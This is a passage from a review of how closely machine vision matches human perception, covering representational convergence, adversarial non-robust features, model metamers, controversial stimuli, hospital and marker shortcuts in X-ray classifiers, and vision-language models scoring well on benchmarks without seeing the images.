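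Researchers still disagree about how much representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that measures of similarity give inconsistent results. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), work by Gröger and colleagues suggests that some of the apparent convergence is chance similarity, which can grow with model size. After they corrected for chance, agreement on nearest neighbours still increased with model size, but agreement on the overall arrangement mostly did not.

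In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed the second trend because it was applied to the best match among many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the pattern of relations between items converges even at large scale, but exact distances converge much less.

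None of this would show that models converge on human vision, since they could all approach a representation that people don't share. Scaling studies test that more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) varied the size of models and the amount of training data. Agreement with behaviour kept rising and closely followed accuracy, while agreement with brain recordings levelled off. Their results therefore support the hypothesis for behaviour, but only up to a certain scale for the brain.

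### When the wrong model fits best

Many of these comparisons fit a network to the human or monkey data before scoring it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the network that scores best after fitting is the one most like the source of the data. Nobody knows which network is most like real people, so they used networks instead of people as the source.

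Researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgments, giving each network its own full matrix $W$, and made the networks' simulated answers as variable as human ones. They then generated artificial judgments from one network, refitted all 20 from scratch to these judgments, and tested them on new ones. If the method worked, the network that generated the judgments would predict the new ones best.

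With a few thousand judgments, the source came first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 judgments and below 80% with 4.2 million. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The method also couldn't reliably identify the type of network. When Avitan and Golan used 30 networks, the winner had the same kind of training objective as the source 73.7% of the time.

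The cow example shows why this happens. Multiplying one unit by ten made a network group pictures by their animals instead of their ground. When every network can be adjusted this freely, several end up making almost the same predictions. On the real judgments, several fitted networks came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than the rest. Allowing less adjustment made the source easier to identify but lowered the networks' match with people.

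This warning does not affect Kumar and colleagues' main results or the unfitted odd-one-out scores. Avitan and Golan caution that their simulations cover only judgments, so the size of the problem for brain recordings is unknown. The errors in the simulations were systematic. One CLIP network often scored best on data that other networks had produced, and networks that needed large adjustments were often outscored on their own data. If the amount of adjustment needed varies with accuracy, fitting could turn the brain curves downwards as well as flatten them by making all networks look equally good.

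### Why the curves bend differently

| Measure | As networks become more accurate |
|---|---|
| Closer of two distorted patches (Kumar and colleagues) | Rises, then falls |
| Odd one out among objects (*Human alignment of neural network representations*) | Hardly changes |
| Neurons predicted by regression (Linsley and colleagues) | Rises, then falls |
| Neurons and scaling (Gokce and Schrimpf) | Rises, then levels off |
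| Decisions decoded from neurons (Qian and colleagues) | Falls |
| Behaviour and scaling (Gokce and Schrimpf) | Rises |

One change in a network can move these measures in different directions. Suppose that a network's evidence for "cow" varies from one cow picture to the next, partly because of features that a monkey's brain also uses and partly because of features that only the network uses. Let the shared part have variance $S$ and the network's own part variance $P$, with the two unrelated. If the monkey's evidence contains only the shared part, the correlation between the two is

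$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+P}}$$

When $S$ and $P$ are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If the network then learns more features of its own, so that $P$ becomes three times as large as $S$, the correlation drops to 0.5, although the network has lost none of the shared features. If the new features help to predict the label, the network's accuracy rises. Its answers may also match people's more often, because both are right more often. A regression that predicts neural responses could give the new features a weight of zero, so its score need not change.

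This could explain why Qian and colleagues found a steady fall where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. It doesn't fully explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues found with regression. Either the shared features became weaker or the method missed them. The method may have missed them because it first reduces a network's activity to fewer dimensions. If this step keeps the directions in which activity varies most, it could discard the shared features in favor of larger new ones before the regression begins.

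The choice of networks also affects the shape of a curve. Kumar and colleagues included networks with very low accuracy, so they could see both the rise and the fall. Most of Qian and colleagues' networks had accuracies between about 60% and 85%, and many were above 70%, where the Brain-Score curve turns. Linsley and colleagues drew their trends along a frontier, as Fel and colleagues had for the ClickMe maps, whereas Qian and colleagues' correlation covers all the networks in their sample.

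## Images built to separate human and machine vision

When Avitan and Golan fitted networks to real similarity judgments, several networks did about equally well, so the judgments could not show which was most like people. Ordinary test pictures have the same problem, because two highly accurate classifiers both label most of them correctly, and those pictures do not show how the classifiers differ. Some of the remaining pictures have wrong labels. Researchers therefore also build images that two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, should respond to differently.

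A picture of a cow on a beach can separate human and machine vision, but someone has to suspect that classifiers rely on grass to recognize cows before thinking to try a beach. A computer search can find differences that nobody had thought of, because it starts from any image and keeps changing it until a network responds in a chosen way.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Adversarial perturbations are the best-known product of such searches. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these perturbations often alter features that predict the label in ordinary pictures but that people do not perceive. Many researchers had previously treated the perturbations as malfunctions, in which a network reacts to quirks unrelated to the classes.

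They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted small changes:

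$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label, as with the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy model.

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For every training picture, they chose a new class, computed a small perturbation that made the network assign it that class, and changed the label to match. A picture might still look like a dog to people, while the network classified it as a cat and its new label was "cat". The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on the ordinary test set, with unaltered pictures and correct labels.

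They made one version of the training set with randomly chosen new classes and another with a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. They also repeated the experiment on ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
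| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the nine classes.

The fixed rule gives the clearest evidence. Someone who learned the class names from these pictures would call dogs cats, and so would mislabel ordinary pictures of dogs. The network could have learned the same thing, because the visible features reliably predicted the new labels during training. But it still labelled 43.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, which the visible features can't explain because they predicted the wrong class. The network must have learned from the perturbations, and the patterns it learned from them must also occur in ordinary pictures.

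This shows directly that a network can gain accuracy on a real test set from features people do not perceive, but not how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy comes from them. Changing these features changed the original network's predictions, so it did respond to them, but it could also use visible features.

Different networks also seem to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. Perturbations computed for the original network more often fooled the designs that did better on the ordinary test set.

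### Replies to the experiment

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each independently replicated the experiment.

Goh pointed out that a perturbation might contain a faint trace of visible features. Suppose a visible feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, so perturbations that each move it by 0.1 towards the new class make it slightly predictive. Goh found that this leakage contributed a little to the result with random labels, but found no evidence of it under the fixed rule, where the visible feature starts out strongly tied to the wrong class and a change of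 0.1 is too small to reverse that.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that did not fool other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Some perturbations are therefore malfunctions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who include the whole original team, accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* and say they never claimed that every perturbation alters a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls perturbations of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs". The evidence that a network relies on imperceptible features for its accuracy is therefore the new network's score on ordinary pictures, since a perturbation can fool a network without altering a useful feature.

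Eric Wallace showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as another network's mistakes. If a network has associated green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on such labels can learn the same association. This suggests that the new network in the original experiment was copying the old one's features. The original team agree, but reply that copying would have produced good test accuracy only if the copied features were useful on ordinary pictures.

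Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of things people do see, such as part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They used an adversarially trained network to make test pictures in which only robust features were useful, then used them to test a network trained under the fixed rule. If that network's features were unrelated to visible ones, it should have done worse than guessing. It scored about 22% to 24% on the nine ImageNet classes, roughly twice the chance level. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 11% to 14%, so the evidence there is weak.

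In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. On a small version of ImageNet, a network that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with complete pictures when only non-robust features were available. Two methods that learn without labels, one by matching altered copies of a picture and one by removing noise, kept at most about 14% with non-robust features and at least 77% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This does not weaken the case against accuracy as a proxy for agreement with human perception, because most classifiers learn from labels, and non-robust features help them score well on tests.

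Researchers also disagree about whether using such features is a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues argue that to a classifier, ears and tails are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether people miss these features because human eyesight is less acute, or because the patterns are spread over the whole image. In that case the network would be detecting something real, but it would still use different features from people, regardless of whose choice is better justified.

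### Different images that a network treats as the same

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's response while people notice almost nothing. Researchers can also do the reverse and change a picture completely while keeping the network's response the same. Nanda and colleagues started from random noise $x$ and adjusted its pixels to reduce

$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2}$$

where $x_t$ is a photograph and $g$ gives the activity of one of the network's layers. When this is close to zero, the layer responds to the adjusted noise almost exactly as it does to the photograph. All later layers receive nearly the same input in both cases, so the network also gives both images the same label.

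People then chose whether the new image looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. In a second test, they matched new images to the right photographs in groups of three, where guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| ImageNet network | Training | Looked more like the photograph | Matched to the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 5.3% | 38.4% |
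| VGG16 | Ordinary | 0% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5% | 91.8% |

People still saw the images made with ordinary networks as noise, but they thought nearly all of those made with adversarially trained networks resembled the photograph. Adversarial training didn't always have this effect. On CIFAR-10, people judged that only 38.8% of the images from an adversarially trained VGG16 looked more like the photograph.

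The result also depends on how the search works. Nanda and colleagues added a term that favoured images that looked different from the photograph, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. For every network, including the adversarially trained ones, the search then found images that looked nothing like the photograph. So even if a plain search finds a recognisable image, the network may also treat unrecognisable images as equivalent to the photograph.

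Jenelle Feather and colleagues call such images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that look identical to people. Nanda and colleagues report that when people were asked to name the class of each image in Feather's 2019 experiments, images matched at a network's early layers were somewhat recognisable, but those matched at late layers were not. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues tested one network's metamers on other networks. Metamers that people could not recognise were mostly unrecognisable to the other networks too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than a general difference between machines and people.

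### Setting two classifiers against each other

A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two models confidently give it different labels. A person who labels it can agree with at most one of the models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When one model was an ordinary network and the other was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. But when both were adversarially trained, the method often produced images that people could not recognise.

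Such images are a poor test of how people and networks separate classes, because classifiers learn to tell lions from frogs, not lions from meaningless patterns. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched only among pictures that could be made by BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet's classes from a list of numbers. BigGAN's pictures nearly always contain something like an object.

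The researchers used four accurate, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they chose two of the classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. The search looked for an image $x$ that minimised

$$-\log P_1(A\mid x)-\log P_2(B\mid x)$$

where $P_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that one classifier gives to its target class $A$, and $P_2(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the other gives to its target class $B$. If both probabilities are 0.99, the sum is about 0.02. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6. A low value therefore requires both classifiers to be confident in conflicting answers.

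Reznik and colleagues used eight classes and kept three images for each pair of classifiers and each assignment of target classes, 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgments. They had no time limit, and for each image they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people on images built to target it |
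|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 49.3% |

A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so random answering does not explain the low scores.

But these scores had to average 50%. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and each classifier was a target equally often. No classifier did much better than the others, and this is the informative result. If one had categorised pictures as people do, it could have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed that such a high score was possible by simulating human choices from one classifier's preferences. That classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

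The four classifiers agreed with people at about the same rate as one another, even on the images that people found easiest. When all ten people chose the same class, the classifiers matched that choice between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, agreement ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%. On a more sensitive measure, which also used the strength of the classifiers' preferences and people's confidence, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, weakly matched people.

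A tie could also occur if all four classifiers were equally good but imperfect models of people. To measure how far classifiers in general differ from people, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make the images, so their scores did not have to average 50%. Their choices matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's choices matched 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. The original four scored similarly on images built to target other classifiers, between 64.6% and 72.0%.

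The 14-point gap may be larger than it would be on other unusual pictures. The search selected images on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, so we should expect similar classifiers to disagree on them too. Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed on only 67.2% of the images. People had no part in the selection, so they had less reason to disagree.

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures did not predict which of the 17 classifiers agreed most with people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether two measures of agreement correlated with ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack or size. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 classifiers, a correlation must be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so these results don't rule out a moderate relationship. They also don't rule out a stronger one over a wider range of accuracies, since all 17 fell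 between 69.6% and 79.6%. Still, among the original four classifiers, the least accurate, ResNet-101, agreed with people significantly more than the most accurate, Swin-L, on images built to target other classifiers.

### Whether robustness brings agreement

These results seem to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made networks much more human-like. Reznik and colleagues also cite experiments in which images optimised to change an adversarially trained network's response had similar effects on people and on neurons in monkeys.

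Adversarial training only covers a small region around each training picture. The classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' study had learned to give the same answer when no pixel changed by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. This teaches a network to ignore some changes that people ignore too. It doesn't directly train the network on a picture that is partly a lion and partly a retriever, which is far from any training photograph. Two networks can therefore resist small changes equally well and still put the boundaries between classes in different places.

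A larger comparison also found that robustness and likeness to human vision are only loosely related. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 models that had scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks, using perturbations of three sizes. Average likeness to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models. Average likeness to human behaviour explained 7.1% for the smallest perturbations and had no significant relationship with robustness for the larger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure whether a model follows shape when shape and texture conflict. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training raises shape bias. Robustness therefore seems to go with some kinds of human agreement, but not necessarily with others.

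### Between a duck and a rabbit

Researchers can also build informative images without aiming them at any particular classifier. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made pictures that change gradually from one animal to another. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. It first converts a description into a list of numbers, and the researchers mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions. If $\alpha$ is the rabbit's share of the mixture, they described each observer's answers with the curve

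$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}$$

The observer is equally likely to answer "duck" or "rabbit" at $\alpha_0$, and $\beta$ determines how sharply the answers change there. Two observers could agree on every clear duck and rabbit but have different values of $\alpha_0$, and ordinary test pictures would not reveal this.

Nineteen people saw each of 300 pictures for half a second. Hu and colleagues gave the same pictures to eight ImageNet classifiers and converted their probabilities into simulated choices. People switched to "rabbit" when the mixture was between 47% and 49% rabbit, depending on how closely the generator had followed the text. The classifiers switched earlier, between 36% and 46%, and most switched more sharply than people did. In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, people again switched closer to the midpoint than the classifiers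 did, but the differences were smaller.

People and classifiers placed the boundary between duck and rabbit at different points. People's boundary was closer to the midpoint, but that does not make them more correct, because the midpoint depends on how the generator represents words. Some of the difference may come from the labels. ImageNet has three classes of rabbit or hare, but Hu and colleagues could count only two classes of duck, drakes and red-breasted mergansers. A picture of another kind of duck might fit neither class well, which could push a classifier towards "rabbit". The classifiers' sharper switching may partly reflect human fatigue or slips, which make people's answers less consistent.

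The classifiers' designs made little difference. Even the brain-inspired CORnet-S was not substantially more like people than the rest. AlexNet was the main exception, favouring "elephant" in the second experiment while the others favoured "rabbit".

### Whether worst-case images matter in ordinary use

Someone choosing a classifier for holiday photographs might object that it will never be given a controversial stimulus. In Reznik and colleagues' study, each search could examine up to 11,000 images, and the researchers ran at least eight searches to get three images they kept. Such a study shows that disagreements exist, but not how often they occur. If such images are rare in use, a classifier can get all of them wrong and its accuracy will hardly fall.

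The comparison is also unequal because nobody can run the same search against a person. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's suggestion that people may have weaknesses that have stayed hidden for this reason. The 17 additional classifiers are a fairer comparison because the search did not target them either, and they still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Hu and colleagues did not target any classifier with their images, and differences appeared there too.

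The objection is weakest against Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which used perturbations only to make the training set. The test pictures were ordinary photographs of the kind classifiers routinely process, so the 43.7% accuracy shows that such pictures contain predictive features that people do not perceive.

Relying on non-robust features may be harmless as long as the pictures come from the same source. In the Distill discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that these features are one case of a wider problem, in which networks rely on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. If so, a network that fails on worst-case images could also fail under everyday changes such as noise or a different camera. But Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often does not carry over to natural ones, so developers need to test for everyday changes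 separately.

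## High scores reached by unintended means in medicine and in multimodal models

Using an X-ray classifier at a different hospital is an everyday change that brings different machines and patients. Researchers have tested such classifiers on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. In two well-documented cases, they traced much of a high score to features unrelated to the disease.

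### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the program that labelled the hospital's reports also counted possible cases as positive.

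A network that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate in Indiana. Medical studies therefore usually report the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training pictures | AUC on new pictures from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
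|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both hospitals | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test pictures, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals, where the hospital itself is a strong clue. Suppose a share $a$ of the pictures with pneumonia and a share $b$ of those without it come from Mount Sinai. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture, and treats pictures from the same hospital as tied, has an AUC of

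$$a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

At the pneumonia rates above, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this rule, which uses only the hospital each image came from. If the rule also ranked patients within each hospital as well as the network did, its AUC would be about 0.93, the same as the network's. Recognising the hospital would therefore be enough to explain the network's high combined score, though the network may not have worked this way, since Mount Sinai's patients may have looked more ill.

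A network trained to recognise which hospital a picture came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH pictures and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency pictures had inverted brightness.

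To test whether pneumonia networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every group, but the rate at each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
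| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks scored better at the two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but this advantage did not carry over to Indiana. Scores in Indiana appeared to decline, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia, which makes each score uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. In the main experiment, the network trained on pictures from both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, so combining hospitals may even have helped. Still, it would have been a mistake to expect its AUC of 0.931 at the two hospitals to hold elsewhere.

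### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first collection combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. For comparison, they assembled a second collection from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative X-rays came from more similar sources.

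DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on one collection had an AUC of 0.992 on new pictures from that collection but only 0.76 on pictures from the other. For networks trained on the second collection, the AUCs were 0.995 and 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing on pictures from the collection they weren't trained on. Taking the pictures from one region had not solved the problem, perhaps because the negative pictures came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

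The researchers also considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better on the other collection. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some images labeled positive might have shown no visible disease, but the gap remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. Because such maps can be misleading, DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative picture. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative picture. It fell only from above 99.9% to about 99% for the positive picture, so the network must have been using other features of that picture. Both changes were larger than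 nearly all those produced by swapping random patches of the same size.

The networks could learn genuine signs too. The researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative pictures resemble positive ones. It made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and borders.

How much a classifier can gain from shortcuts depends on how its images were collected. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the collection contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only the shortcuts it tests for. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning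 models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, so that a classifier can't infer the diagnosis from the hospital.

### Signals that specialists cannot see

A network can use features that people miss without taking a shortcut. Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks to identify a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, where eye specialists see no sign of it. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The labels in these studies did not depend on anyone's reading of the images, so the networks would have been less accurate if they had agreed with the specialists.

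The same feature can be a real signal for one question and a shortcut for another. A network needs signs of a patient's sex to determine sex, whether or not people can see those signs. But if more men than women in a collection have COVID-19, a network could use the same signs to predict the disease without detecting any lung damage. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify sex at new hospitals, so this shortcut could raise the score there too. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but this is a rough estimate because they did not measure how much the networks relied on sex or on other shortcuts that also work at new hospitals.

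Testing at new hospitals is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A stricter test compares patients with and without the disease who share the suspected shortcut, such as patients of the same sex at the same hospital. If the network still separates the two groups, the shortcut cannot fully explain its accuracy. Researchers can also change only the suspected feature in the picture, as with the markers. Both methods require someone to suspect the right feature, but Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted brightness only after their network had separated the departments.

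A feature's usefulness for diagnosis also depends on why it predicts the disease. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs in an archive show a tube. A classifier that detects only tubes would find 80 of the 100 cases, and it might do as well on other hospitals' archives. But it would find none of the patients arriving in an emergency department, because doctors insert the tube only after diagnosis. A subtle change in the lung that doctors had never noticed could still help with diagnosis, because it would be present before treatment.

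Whether a classifier should agree with humans depends on what makes a label correct. A photograph shows a cow if people who look carefully would say so, and a classifier that consistently disagrees with them is wrong. A laboratory test can show that a patient has COVID-19 even if radiologists see nothing in the X-ray, so a network that disagrees with them may be right. Its answers should match the test results, including at new hospitals and among otherwise similar patients. It is still useful for the network to rely on the same features as radiologists, because a doctor can check signs that are visible in the lung. Features that people can't see may also be less dependable, as with the non-robust features that an attacker can reverse.

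### Answering questions about missing pictures

Some vision-language models can score well without receiving a picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, each model described the missing picture, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. When asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

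The researchers then removed the pictures or video frames from six established benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested four models. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that answers 50% of the questions correctly without images and 70% with them has a mirage score of 0.71. The models averaged between about 0.7 and 0.8. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.60 to 0.99 and tended to be highest for medical benchmarks.

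But the score does not correct for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model could have a mirage score of 0.71 without learning anything from the text. This matters for VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, whose 430 questions all have yes-or-no answers. If guessing gives an accuracy of $c$, we can subtract it from both accuracies:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without images}-c}{\text{accuracy with images}-c}$$

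For accuracies of 50% and 70%, the corrected score is 0 with two answer options, 0.56 with four and 0.60 with five. The next table applies the correction to MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope pictures, assuming five options per question. The accuracies without images come from the published counts of correct answers.

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
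|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep more than half of their advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro keeps much less, although it is the most accurate of the three with images. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, images added less accuracy than the model had without them. But by their own counts, images added 36.7 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA, more than the 32.1% it scored without them.

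Random guessing cannot explain these results, so the text must contain clues. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. They infer that a model relies more on hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were present. This is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and the extra instruction may have affected its answers for other reasons. Telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the benchmark also raised its accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to that benchmark, or even some of the questions, during training.

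Researchers trained a small, text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it did better than all the vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Clues in the questions were therefore enough for a score above the human level. This does not show that the larger models used the same clues, because the small model was trained on questions from the same benchmark.

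### Removing the questions that need no picture

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without an image. Doing this for three models on three benchmarks left 23% to 26% of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

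Both figures partly reflect how the questions were selected. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the method would delete about half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues. Every model's text-based answer to the remaining questions was wrong. A model that still follows the text on these questions will score below the 20% expected from guessing, which may be why GPT-5.1 did. The researchers advise using the results only to compare the models involved.

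Test designers can also reduce the role of guessing from the start. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, wrote 2,366 questions about pictures connected with Polish language and culture, and revised or removed those that models could answer without the picture. They repeated each multiple-choice question with the options in rotated positions and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. With four options, a model guessing at random each time would succeed on only 0.4% of the questions, and one that always chose the first option would never succeed. A clue in the wording can still give away the answer wherever it appears in the list, so the designers also need to test models without the picture.

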